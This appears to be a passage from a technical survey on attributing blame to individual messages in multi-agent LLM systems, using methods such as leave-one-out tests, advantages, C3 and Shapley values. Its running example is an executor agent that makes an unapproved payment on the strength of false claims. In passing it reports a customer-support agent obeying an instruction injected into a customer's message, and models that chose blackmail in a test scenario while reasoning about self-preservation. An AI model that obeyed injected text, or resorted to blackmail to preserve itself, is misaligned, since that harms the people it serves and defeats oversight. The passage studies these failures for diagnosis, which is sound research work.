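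Replacing the message with neutral text prevented most of the violations in the first group but introduced some in the second, where the original message had been preventing them. The pooled effect of about 16 points describes neither kind of message. Someone investigating a single run should therefore check what the message recommended before applying a study's average to it.

The differences between models largely followed the same split. Sonnet 5 never recommended direct action in 240 messages, and its messages added no violations. Qwen3 Next recommended it in 78 of 240, and its messages added 31.7 points. Because the same model wrote each message and acted on it, the experiment can't show whether a Sonnet 5 executor would have resisted a bad recommendation.

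Changing only the sender's label moved the violation rate from 22.7% to 22.2%, which could be chance. It changed the executor's action in 60 of the 959 cases, but many of those changes may also be chance. When Zhu repeated 192 prompts verbatim, the action varied in 14 of them, or 7.3%. Withholding the message removed 209 of the 218 violations in the follow-up and created 31 new ones, so a study of only the runs with violations would have exaggerated the benefit. The choice of placebo seems to have mattered little, since different neutral vocabularies gave the same 18.8-point effect on a smaller set.

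The main limitation is that the tasks are synthetic and end after one action, so there are no later messages to regenerate and the executor can't notice a problem or ask another agent. In a longer run, a bad recommendation might do less harm because an agent catches it, or more because others repeat it. No human reviewer checked that the scenarios and rules were realistic, and Zhu designed the follow-ups after seeing earlier results. Still, for these models and tasks, a recommendation's direct effect on the next action is very clear.

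### E2-Explainer: blocking one link at a time

The same test works for a link if the investigator withholds everything sent over it. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, do this to find out which links a system can do without. Their method, E2-Explainer, takes a communication graph that another program has designed, blocks one link and runs the whole system again with every other link open. If *Q* is the average task score over five runs, the link's contribution is

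*u* = max(0, *Q*(all links) − *Q*(without this link)).

Blocking a link often leaves the score unchanged, so Li and colleagues add a second measure, how much more the final answers vary in meaning across the five runs once the link is gone. They weight the task score 0.8 and this measure 0.2. They then rank the links, keep the best and train a small neural network on the results from 40 questions per benchmark. The network can predict which links to keep in a new graph without the tests being repeated.

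Li and colleagues used the predictions to remove a quarter of the links and a fifth of the agents. Across graphs from four design programs, this cut token use by 20.1% to 25.6% and raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 0.44 to 1.09 points. Most of the saving came from removing agents. On graphs from one of the programs, removing three quarters of the links but no agents saved only 5.3%. The re-runs seem to provide useful information, since accuracy on 153 general-knowledge questions fell from 79.7% to 75.8% when the ranking left out the task score.

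The measure suits a designer who wants a cheaper system better than an investigator who wants to explain a harm. It sets negative values to zero, so a link that damages the result gets the same task score as one that does nothing. It also uses too few runs. With only five, if the system solves a task half the time, a link with no effect will receive an average contribution of about 0.12, because the formula counts chance differences only when they are positive. These errors may partly average out when the network trains on many graphs, but they make a single link's score weak evidence about a single run.

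Li and colleagues also measure each link with all the others in place and do not block several at once. Single-message tests have the same limitation, and it determines the result in the payment run.

### Leave-one-out in the payment run

The *leave-one-out effect* of a message is the change in the expected outcome when we remove that message and keep the others. When we remove one of the claims, we have to let Coordinator's instruction change, for the reason given above. Coordinator's rule is *c* = max(*s*, *a*), and Executor pays if and only if *c* = 1.

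| Message withheld | *s* | *a* | *c* | Outcome score | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Scout's claim | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Archivist's claim | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Coordinator's instruction | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

The two false claims each have an effect of zero because they are redundant. When the test withholds Scout's claim, Archivist's is still there and is enough to trigger the payment, and the same is true in reverse. Each zero correctly shows that the payment would have gone through without that claim, given that the other one arrived. But if both claims had been withheld, Coordinator would not have told Executor to pay. The table is easy to misread as a complete division of the blame in which the false claims had no part, because the effects happen to add up to 1, the whole outcome.

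More re-runs will not change these zeros, but a different replacement might. If Scout sends nothing, a language model acting as Coordinator has one report of approval and no particular reason to doubt it. If Scout sends "I found no approval", the model has two conflicting reports and might well stop and ask, which the example's fixed rule does not allow.

Redundancy can also be partial. Suppose that either claim alone would lead to a payment 80% of the time, and that the two work independently. Together they lead to one 96% of the time, since 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Withholding one claim then lowers the rate by only 16 percentage points, although that claim alone would have raised it from 0% to 80%. With 20 re-runs with the claim and 20 without it, the usual margin of error for the difference is about 20 points, so the investigator would probably find no clear effect for either claim.

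If Coordinator had needed both claims before acting, the test would have given too much credit instead of too little. Withholding any one of the three messages would have prevented the payment, so each would have scored 1, for a total of 3 from a single payment. *Causal Agent Replay* reproduced this double counting in a simulated failure that required two bad steps.

Messages also affect one another's influence in real systems. Yang and colleagues found interactions between pairs of messages that were larger than the variation between runs with identical inputs in teams built on the model Gemma, though not clearly in teams built on gpt-oss. A quick check is to withhold the suspected messages together before concluding that any one of them had no effect. A more thorough approach is to average each message's effect over many combinations of the other messages, as Shapley values do.

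## Comparing a message with what the agent might have said instead

So far the investigator has written the replacement messages, either placebos or corrections. The agent can also produce them. If the software restores the run to the moment before Scout writes and lets Scout write again, Scout may write something different. After enough repetitions, the investigator knows whether the recorded message was worse than what Scout tends to write at that point.

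The *advantage* of a message *m* is the expected outcome score after that message, minus the expected outcome score just before the agent writes:

*A*(*m*) = E[outcome | trace so far, *m*] − E[outcome | trace so far].

Suppose that Scout falsely reports an approval in 20% of redraws and otherwise reports that it found none. A payment follows 90% of the false reports and 10% of the truthful ones. Before Scout writes, the chance of a payment is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The false report has an advantage of 0.90 − 0.26 = 0.64, and the truthful one has an advantage of 0.10 − 0.26 = −0.16. A positive advantage is bad here because an outcome score of 1 means harm. The advantages average to zero when weighted by how often Scout writes each report, because a message is always compared with what the same agent tends to write.

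Advantages also add up along a run. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) splits a result into the average result from the starting point, the advantages of the actions, and luck, meaning changes that the environment makes by chance. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the same sum works when an agent sees only a history of observations. For a run with a single final score,

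outcome = expected outcome at the start + sum of the advantages + luck.

If the order database failed just before the payment, the resulting change in the expected outcome would count as luck rather than any agent's doing.

### How C3 estimates an advantage

Chen and colleagues built C3 for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training makes its rewarded outputs more likely. A team gets one reward at the end of a run, so the training program needs to work out which messages earned it. At each decision point, C3 does three things:

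1. *Sampling.* It gives the agent the same input again and draws *n* messages, at least two.
2. *Continuation.* For each message, it restores the trace up to that point, inserts the message and lets the remaining agents finish the run, one or more times. The average score is the message's estimated value.
3. *Comparison.* From each message's value, it subtracts the average value of the other messages, weighted by how many continuations each one had.

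Suppose C3 draws four messages and continues each four times, and harm follows in 4, 1, 0 and 1 of the continuations, respectively. The first message's estimated advantage is its rate of harm minus a baseline, the average rate for the other three, which gives 1 − (0.25 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.83. Including the first message in the baseline would lower the estimate to 1 − 6/16 = 0.63, because a harmful message would raise the average that C3 compares it with.

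The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many repetitions. The expected average outcome over a message's continuations is that message's true value. Each of the other messages is an independent draw from the same agent with the same input, so its expected value is the expected outcome at that point. Any fixed-weight average of these messages' values has the same expectation. Subtracting this expectation from the message's true value gives the advantage. This requires that the trace contain the full state, that the continuations be independent, and that the number of continuations for each message not depend on the results. An investigator who keeps adding continuations to whichever message looks worst violates the last condition.

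An investigator can also use C3 to evaluate a recorded message. The investigator substitutes the recorded message for one of the draws, runs new continuations from it, and leaves the recorded outcome out of the average. The proof still applies because it holds for any given message.

### What deletion measures instead

Deleting a message compares it with silence. Suppose a payment happens 5% of the time when Scout sends nothing. Deletion then gives the false report a score of 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 and the truthful one 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05. Both scores are 0.21 higher than the corresponding advantages, which is the effect of having Scout write at all (0.26 − 0.05). By this measure the truthful report looks slightly harmful, even though a payment is less likely after it than after Scout's messages on average.

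This is the offset in Chen and colleagues' proposition about deletion. They show that the offset is at most the amount the expected score can vary with what a later agent reads, multiplied by how far deletion shifts the distribution of what that agent reads. The shift is close to its maximum when agents almost never write empty messages and later agents read each message word for word.

The limit doesn't determine how large the offset is in practice, so Chen and colleagues measured it at the first message of a three-agent chain, on 150 mathematics questions. In 52 cases, the message had an above-average influence on the final answer and the alternatives had different estimated values. The offset's average size was 0.20 in those cases and 0.135 in the other 98. Some of that must be sampling noise. In the 52 cases, the positive and negative offsets nearly cancelled, leaving an average of +0.02,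 so a designer averaging over many runs might miss a distortion that matters in a single run. A fixed placeholder message gave about the same results as an empty one.

Deletion is easier to justify for training. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) scores the first agent in a pair by subtracting what the second agent achieves alone from what the pair achieves together. The second agent's solo result doesn't depend on what the first agent wrote, so subtracting it does not bias the first agent's training and can make it less noisy.

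### How well C3 ranks messages

To check C3, Chen and colleagues used a team of two agents, one that plans a solution to a mathematics problem and one that carries it out. They continued each of four alternative plans 16 more times and used the results as a reference. With only 4 continuations per plan, C3's ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73 with the reference, so C3 was close to the highest correlation this reference allowed.

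The usual alternative is a critic, a model that predicts the outcome from the text without continuing the run. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and training on up to four times as much data did not close the gap.

Reliability was much lower for longer chains. For these, Chen and colleagues split each message's four continuations in half and checked whether the two halves gave similar rankings of the messages. The table also gives the variance of the messages' true values, which a ranking has to detect, and the variance that chance adds to an average of four continuations.

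| Team | Agreement between halves | Variance of true values | Variance from chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-agent chain | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 2 agents, 2 turns each | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 4 agents, 2 of them in parallel | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| 3-agent chain | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 5-agent chain | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10-agent chain | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The drop occurred mainly because the alternatives barely differed in value. All these figures are for the first message of the run, and in the ten-agent chain the first agent only restates the problem. It may still be possible to rank later messages in a ten-agent team, since one sent just before the final answer could matter a great deal.

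Training with C3 also worked well. The two-agent team then solved 82.8% of the problems in the MATH500 test, compared with 74.5% after training with a method that gives every message in a run the same credit and 69.3% after training with one that uses a critic. On three other tests, the differences between C3 and the equal-credit method could be due to chance. These models had to keep each message under 512 tokens, and some of the gain may come from learning to fit the limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already solved 88.5% of MATH500, and C3 raised this only to 89.5%. Training with C3 used 37% fewer tokens than training with the critic, because C3 regenerates only the messages after the decision point.

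### Good enough for training, too noisy for blame

Chen and colleagues also work out how much chance affects one estimated advantage. Let *s*² be the variance of the outcome once the message is fixed, *n* the number of alternatives and *B* the total number of continuations, shared equally. Each message then gets *B*/*n* continuations, which contributes a variance of *s*²*n*/*B*. The baseline averages over the other *n* − 1 messages and contributes *s*²*n*/(*B*(*n* − 1)). The sum is

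noise variance = *s*²*n*² / (*B*(*n* − 1)).

In tests on the six teams, the observed noise was 0.90 to 1.07 times this prediction. The formula does not include the number of agents, though in a longer run more decision points share a given budget.

For an outcome that is harmful half the time, *s*² = 0.25. With 4 alternatives and 16 continuations, the noise variance is 0.25 × 16/(16 × 3) ≈ 0.083, so the standard deviation is about 0.29. A message that made no difference would get an estimated advantage above 0.29 roughly one time in six. The investigator needs 0.25 × 16/(3 × 0.0025) ≈ 533 continuations for this one message to reduce the standard deviation to 0.05.

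Even that isn't quite enough, because the formula treats the four alternatives as fixed. In the example where Scout writes a false report 20% of the time, the three other draws might contain no false reports, or two. This variation adds a standard deviation of about 0.18 that no number of continuations will remove. An investigator who cares only about the recorded message can avoid the problem by running 200 continuations of that message and one continuation of each of 200 fresh draws. The standard deviation is then at most 0.05, including the chance in both the draws and the continuations.

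Training can tolerate noisy estimates because it uses thousands of them, and unbiased errors tend to cancel. Someone who blames Scout's message is relying on a single estimate. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) shows that such estimates can establish little, using one agent playing a text game about household tasks. At each of 172 points, Zhang continued the game 16 times from the original action and 16 times from each of four alternatives, then repeated this with new random seeds. In the second set, the interval for the original action's effect excluded zero at only 3 of the 172 points, and the median interval was 0.589 wide.

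The two sets had a linear correlation of 0.736 but a rank correlation of 0.330, which suggests that the few large effects were repeatable but the order of the many small ones mostly wasn't. Agreement was better within single runs, with a median rank correlation of 0.6 in the runs where Zhang could calculate one. Results are even less reliable with one continuation per alternative. Matteson found that repeating the same measurement of a token's effect gave a different result in 9% to 23% of cases.

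### When redrawing one step redraws the rest

*Causal Agent Replay* uses redraws to find the step that caused a single agent's failure. It keeps everything before a step, draws that step again from the same model, lets the run continue several times, and compares the rate of harm with the recorded outcome.

Suppose a run has three steps and only the second affects the outcome. That step goes wrong 20% of the time, and it went wrong in the recorded run.

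| Step redrawn | Harm in the re-runs | Fall from the recorded run | Advantage of the recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (harmless) | 20% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 (decisive) | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 (harmless) | 100% | 0 | 0 |

The first step appears to matter as much as the second, but only because redrawing it gives the second step another chance to go right. The paper's rule is to choose the latest step whose effect is distinguishable from zero, called the point of commitment. Here, that rule correctly picks the second step.

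The rule can go wrong when several steps matter. Suppose that one step raises the chance of harm from 5% to 90%, and a later one raises it from 90% to 100%. With 20 re-runs of each step, the later effect would probably be too small to detect, and the rule would select the earlier step. With 1,000 re-runs of each, it would select the later one, so the result depends on the number of re-runs. Using advantages avoids this problem. If nothing else random happens between steps, the investigator can calculate them from the same re-runs by subtracting the next step's fall from each step's fall. In the table, this gives 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 for the first step and 0.80 − 0 = 0.80 for the second.

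*HPFA* (2026) uses nearly the opposite rule. It looks for the earliest step whose replacement could make the run succeed, and treats later repairable steps as consequences of that one. Because it resamples everything after the replacement, a harmless early step could qualify by luck unless the run is resampled the same number of times with the original step kept.

Neither rule can describe a failure that needs two bad steps. *Causal Agent Replay* simulates one in which harm occurs only if both steps go wrong. The total effect to divide is 0.91, which implies that each step goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Redrawing from the first step removes 0.91 of the harm and redrawing only the second removes 0.70, which adds up to far more than the total. The paper's other estimator, which uses Shapley values to average over combinations of steps, gave the two steps 0.44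 and 0.45, close to the exact answer of 0.455 each, and gave an irrelevant third step about zero.

The advantages in this example do add up to 0.91, but they are unequal. The first bad step raises the chance of harm from 0.09 to 0.30, an advantage of 0.21, and the second raises it from 0.30 to 1, an advantage of 0.70. The two steps are equally necessary and equally likely to go wrong, so the difference comes entirely from their order. If either step alone had been enough to cause harm, as with Scout's and Archivist's claims, the first would have had the larger advantage.

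The paper checks its estimators only on simulated models like these, where the right answer is known. It also demonstrates the method on a customer-support agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's message and issues a refund. The method attributes the outcome to the decision to refund and not to the later call that made the payment. This is plausible, but nobody knows the true effects in that run. The demonstrations use simulated tools, so they don't test the method on a system with real side effects.

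### Giving both continuations the same luck

Using the same random numbers to continue from the original message and from the alternative removes some of the noise. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, do this for an agent that answers questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Their method, TWICE, sets the random number for choosing each token by the token's turn, line and position, so later turns reuse the same numbers even if the alternative differs in length from the original. If the change doesn't affect what the agent does next, the two continuations match and the estimated effect is exactly zero.

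Surio and colleagues compared the estimates with a reference based on 128 continuations for each of 1,036 decisions. Among decisions with an effect of at least 0.05 in either direction, TWICE got the sign wrong 6.9% of the time, compared with 21.7% for a method that continues the alternative with fresh randomness and 31.8% for giving every decision in a run the same credit.

The method needs control over how the server picks tokens, which customers of a hosted model rarely have. It also works less well over long continuations, where small differences build up. *Causal Agent Replay* mentions shared random numbers as a possible improvement but describes them as hard to use once the agents' inputs have diverged.

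A model of the randomness can also help show how an action had its effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, examine a simulated patient whose treatment by a clinician and an AI assistant failed. Overriding the assistant at one step would have given the treatment an estimated 82% chance of success. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition. The same method could separate the effect Scout's claim had through Coordinator from the effect it had by changing an order record. But it requires a model of the environment and assumptions about its randomness, which nobody has for most teams of language models.

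### When the agent would have said the same thing anyway

Now suppose that Scout makes the false claim in 99% of redraws. Before Scout writes, the chance of a payment is 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.892, so the claim's advantage is only 0.008. But compared with a corrected message, the false claim raises the chance of a payment by 0.80. Together, these results suggest that the problem lies in whatever makes Scout reliably wrong, such as its instructions, its model or a document it read, rather than in an unlucky draw.

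In the original payment example, where every agent follows a fixed rule, all three messages have an advantage of zero, including Coordinator's instruction, which had a leave-one-out effect of 1. The payment was certain from the start, so no message could make it more likely. *Before the Fall* describes a check for this situation, which compares the probability of failure from a point in the run with the probability from the beginning. If the probability from the beginning is already close to 1, searching for a decisive message is probably a waste of time.

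An agent's habits can also make a harmful message look good. If Scout's messages lead to a payment 90% of the time and this one did 50% of the time, its advantage is −0.40, even if it was false. That comparison may be useful to someone training Scout, but it's a poor reason to excuse the message.

One remedy is to count only the redraws that differ in meaning from the original. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) do this in *Thought Anchors* for sentences in a single model's reasoning, with 100 continuations per sentence. They use a program to measure similarity of meaning and discard redraws too close to the original. But if Scout repeats its claim 99% of the time, an investigator would need about 100 draws to find one usable alternative, and whatever made that draw unusual might affect the outcome too.

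The claim may also come back later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that models often restate an idea after a redraw has removed it, so they kept redrawing until it stayed away. They applied this to the reasoning of four models that had chosen blackmail in a test scenario. Sentences about self-preservation sound like a motive, but they disappeared after about one to four redraws, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more, so an investigator who judged sentences by how alarming they sounded would have picked the wrong ones.

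Macar and colleagues also found evidence against relying only on corrections written by the investigator. Handwritten sentences inserted to discourage blackmail had no effect on the nearby reasoning in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced itself. Handwritten text also had much less effect on the final decision. This may be because it didn't fit the model's train of thought. Such a mismatch may matter less between agents, because Scout's report doesn't have to read like Coordinator's own reasoning. Still, if a handwritten correction has no effect, it is worth searching Scout's redraws for a truthful report and trying that before concluding that the false claim was harmless.

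## Dividing credit among messages that act together

In the payment run, withholding one message at a time gave each redundant claim a score of 0. If Coordinator had needed both claims, the same test would have given every message credit for the whole payment. Both results arise because the test compares the full run only with runs that lack one message. To divide credit better, the investigator has to find out what happens when several messages are missing at once.

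### The value of a coalition

A *coalition* is a subset of the messages that the investigator keeps active while removing or replacing the rest. The *coalition value* *v*(*K*) is the expected outcome score when only the messages in *K* are active. Suppose S is Scout's claim, A is Archivist's claim and C is Coordinator's instruction. Executor pays only if Coordinator tells it to, and Coordinator does so only after receiving at least one claim. So *v* is 1 for {S, C}, {A, C} and {S, A, C}, and 0 for the other five coalitions, including the empty one.

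The value of {C} depends on how the investigator keeps an instruction after removing the claims it answered. The investigator could let Coordinator write a new message without the claims. Coordinator then sends no instruction, and *v*({C}) = 0. Or the investigator could insert the recorded instruction, which tells Executor to pay although nobody reported an approval. Then *v*({C}) = 1, and the instruction gets all the credit under any rule based on these values. Inserting the recorded words repeats the mistake of editing a transcript without regenerating the later messages, so the calculations below let Coordinator write a new message. The disadvantage is that C now stands for whatever Coordinator sends, and the wording may differ between coalitions.

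Jiang and colleagues object that a set of agents or components doesn't define what is being measured, because the same set can have different effects under different execution orders and routing rules. They are right, but an investigator can state the rule for later messages along with the result, and check whether another reasonable rule would change the result.

The replacement for a removed message matters just as much, and can change how credit is divided for the same recorded run. If the investigator removes a claim and puts nothing in its place, either claim alone is enough to cause a payment. But if the investigator replaces it with "I found no approval", and Coordinator stops whenever its two reports conflict, then a payment requires both false claims, and the three messages should share the credit equally.

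### Shapley values in the payment run

The *Shapley value* treats the messages as if they joined the coalition one at a time, in random order. Each message gets credit for the change in coalition value when it joins, and its share is the average of that change over all orders:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*K*|! (*n* − |*K*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*K* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*K*)]

Here *n* is the number of messages, and the sum runs over every coalition *K* that leaves out message *i*. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *K* join before *i*. These orders are used only for averaging and don't depend on when the agents sent the messages, so C can join before S.

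| Order of joining | Message that raises the value from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| S, A, C | C |
| A, S, C | C |
| S, C, A | C |
| A, C, S | C |
| C, S, A | S |
| C, A, S | A |

The instruction gets 4/6 = 2/3, and each false claim gets 1/6. The shares add up to 1, and the claims no longer look harmless. If Coordinator had needed both claims, whichever message was added last would have triggered the payment, so each message would have received 1/3. *Causal Agent Replay* similarly split its two-step failure almost equally.

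The method also works when messages only change the probability of an outcome. Suppose again that either claim alone leads to a payment 80% of the time, and both together 96%. The Shapley values are about 0.587 for the instruction and 0.187 for each claim, which add up to 0.96. The leave-one-out effects are 0.96, 0.16 and 0.16, which add up to 1.28. Even if the payment happened in the recorded run, the Shapley values do not add up to 1, because they divide the expected outcome rather than the recorded one.

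*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) bases a coalition's value on its power to prevent an outcome. In the payment run, withholding the instruction alone would have prevented the payment, and so would withholding both claims, but withholding only one claim would not. Giving a value of 1 to each coalition that could prevent the payment produces the same shares as before, 2/3 for the instruction and 1/6 for each claim. The two methods always agree, because reversing the order in which messages join turns one calculation into the other.

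The shares still depend on the question, as an example from Baier and colleagues shows. A prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. If the question is who had the power at the start to prevent the death, guard 3 gets 2/3 of the responsibility and the others get 1/6 each. Now suppose that guard 1 loaded the gun, guard 2 didn't shoot and guard 3 did. If the question is who could have prevented the death given what they knew at the time, guard 3 gets all the responsibility. If guard 3 shot only because guard 1 had loaded the gun, and the question is who would have prevented the death by acting differently, guards 1 and 3 get 1/2 each. All these shares are Shapley values, but Baier and colleagues say that they aren't meant to be compared across kinds of responsibility, courses of events or models, so 1/6 in one run doesn't mean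 the same as 1/6 in another.

### Do the axioms suit blame?

The case for Shapley values rests on axioms. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* credits L. S. Shapley with introducing these axioms to define the expected payoff in a cooperative game. The axioms are often given as efficiency, symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, proved that these four determine the value even if they apply only to one game and those built from its subgames. Anyone who wants different shares for the same coalition values must therefore reject at least one axiom. The axioms were meant for payoffs, so each is worth checking before it is used to divide blame.

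*Efficiency* requires the shares to add up to the whole, *v*(all messages) − *v*(no messages). An insurer dividing a bill needs this, but responsibility need not add up this way. If two people's actions were each necessary for a harm, it is reasonable to hold both fully responsible.

Efficiency also requires the shares to add up to the whole harm, whichever players the investigator counts. Executor's decision to pay is not a message, so it gets no share above, although Executor could have checked for an approval. Suppose the investigator adds this decision as a fourth player, and it is as necessary for the payment as the instruction is. The instruction and the decision then get 5/12 each and each claim gets 1/12, which halves Scout's share even though Scout did the same thing.

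*Symmetry* gives equal shares to messages that make the same difference to every coalition. This seems right for causal contribution, but not necessarily for blame. If Scout invented the approval and Archivist copied it from a convincing forgery, most people would blame Scout more, but the coalition values don't record how each agent came to report the approval.

Under the *null player* axiom, a message gets zero credit if adding it to a coalition never changes the coalition's value. An agent whose status reports had no effect therefore gets no blame, but neither does an agent that sent a false claim in a message nobody opened. A rule for measuring causal contribution should ignore failed attempts, though someone judging the sender's conduct might count them.

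*Additivity* says that if an outcome score is the sum of two scores, a message's share is the sum of its shares for each. Shapley values calculated from expected outcomes therefore equal the average of those calculated from individual random outcomes, which is useful when agents behave differently each time. But some harms are not the sum of smaller harms. If a company goes bankrupt when it loses more than €10,000, two mistaken payments of €6,000 each will bankrupt it together, though neither would alone. Scoring the payments separately and adding the results would miss the bankruptcy, so the investigator has to score it directly.

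### What a negative share means

Shapley values can be negative. Suppose that another agent, Reviewer, warns Executor that the approval looks doubtful, and that the warning lowers the chance of payment after an instruction from 1 to 0.6. Executor pays anyway. The Shapley values are:

| Message | Share |
|---|---|
| Coordinator's instruction | 0.50 |
| Scout's claim | 0.13 |
| Archivist's claim | 0.13 |
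| Reviewer's warning | −0.17 |
| Total | 0.60 |

The warning lowered the chance of harm by an average of 0.17 across the orders of joining. The other shares add up to 0.77, which is more than the expected harm because the warning offset part of their effect. In a division of costs, the negative share would mean paying Reviewer, which few people would want. Setting it to zero would make the shares add up to more than the expected harm. The clearest solution is probably to report harm and prevention separately.

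A share near zero also needs checking, because a message might raise the chance of harm in some coalitions and lower it in others, so that the effects cancel. The investigator can distinguish this from no effect by looking at the change in each coalition before averaging.

### How counting messages changes the shares

Suppose that *k* agents send Coordinator the same false claim, and any one of these claims is enough, together with the instruction, to cause the payment. The instruction comes before every claim in 1 of every *k* + 1 orders and completes the payment in the rest, so its share is *k*/(*k* + 1). The claims split the remaining 1/(*k* + 1) equally, so each gets 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)).

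| Copies of the claim | Instruction | Each claim | All claims together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/110 | 1/11 |

As more agents repeat the claim, more of the credit goes to the instruction. This is partly reasonable, because the instruction is the only single message that would prevent the payment if blocked. But it is a strange way to divide blame, because a false claim is harder for Coordinator to doubt when ten agents repeat it than when only one makes it.

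The same happens if one agent repeats itself. Suppose Scout sends its claim twice and Archivist sends it once, making three copies. Each of Scout's messages gets 1/12, so its total stays at 1/6. Archivist's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12, although Archivist did nothing differently. The instruction's share rises from 2/3 to 3/4. If Scout sends its claim *m* times, its total is *m*/((*m* + 1)(*m* + 2)), which is 0.15 for three messages and 0.08 for ten. So an agent could reduce its share of the blame by repeating a false claim.

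Dividing a necessary message has the opposite effect. If Coordinator sends the amount and the account number separately, and Executor needs both, the two messages get 5/12 of the credit each. Together they get 5/6, whereas a single message would get 2/3, even if Coordinator split the message only because of a length limit.

The investigator should therefore decide what counts as one message before calculating any shares. They could treat one sender's repetitions of a claim as a single player and keep or remove them together. In the example, this brings Archivist's share back to 1/6 and the instruction's back to 2/3. Scout's total is still 1/6, which its two messages can split equally. But grouping everything an agent sends would hide a change of mind, such as Scout's later correction of a false claim.

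### Actual causation

Another approach is to determine whether each message was a cause of the outcome, without dividing a total among the messages. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have happened *but for* the event. Halpern (2015) explains in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* that this test fails when there is a backup. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, but it doesn't pass the test because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway.

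Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, solve this by testing the event under a *contingency*, an imagined change to other facts. They describe a situation with variables and equations that determine how each variable depends on others, as in *c* = max(*s*, *a*). Roughly, an event is an *actual cause* of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
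2. Under some contingency, changing the event prevents the outcome, while leaving it in place still produces the outcome. The latter must hold even if the variables between the event and the outcome are reset to their actual values.
3. The event contains no unnecessary parts. "Scout made the claim and wrote politely" isn't a cause if the claim alone meets the other conditions.

If Archivist had sent nothing, the payment would have depended on Scout's claim, so Scout's claim is an actual cause. By the same reasoning, Archivist's claim is also an actual cause. The payment depends on the instruction even with the other messages unchanged, so the instruction is a cause without any contingency.

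Halpern later tightened the definition so that a contingency can hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Under this version, Scout's claim alone is not a cause, because Archivist made the same claim and the contingency cannot remove it. The two claims together are a cause, and each is part of it. The choice of version makes little difference here, but an investigator who writes that Scout's message "was an actual cause" should say which one they used.

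Timing can distinguish messages that look the same in the coalition values. Suppose that Coordinator acts on Scout's claim before opening Archivist's, but would have acted on Archivist's if Scout had sent nothing. Both claims still have a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/6, because both measures use only the final outcome of each coalition. Halpern and Pearl's approach can add variables for which claim Coordinator acted on, as it does for which rock hit the bottle, and then it counts only Scout's claim as a cause.

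Baier and colleagues disagree that such a difference should affect responsibility. They argue that if two assassins independently shoot someone at the same time, it makes no moral or legal difference which bullet arrived first.

In the payment run, Scout's claim is the better answer to the question of which message set off the payment, but Archivist behaved no better than Scout. The result also depends on which variables the analyst chooses. Halpern and Pearl accept this and argue that people should debate which model best describes the situation.

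### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern use actual causation to define an event's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome. The degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* now means the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on the event. If the event isn't a cause, its degree is 0. When a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. After an 11–0 win, five other voters would have to switch before one supporter's vote mattered, so each supporter has a degree of 1/6.

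In the payment run, one fact, Archivist's claim, must change before the payment depends on Scout's claim. The reverse is also true, so each claim has a degree of 1/2. The payment already depends on the instruction, so the instruction has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 2 rather than 1 because each measures how close a message came to being decisive, not its share of the credit.

| Case | Message | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
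|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either claim is enough | Instruction | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| | Each of 2 claims | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| | *Total* | *1* | *1* | *2* |
| Both claims are needed | Instruction | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| | Each of 2 claims | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| | *Total* | *3* | *1* | *3* |
| Either is enough, and Scout repeats its claim | Instruction | 1 | 3/4 | 1 |
| | Each of 3 claims | 0 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| | *Total* | *1* | *1* | *2* |

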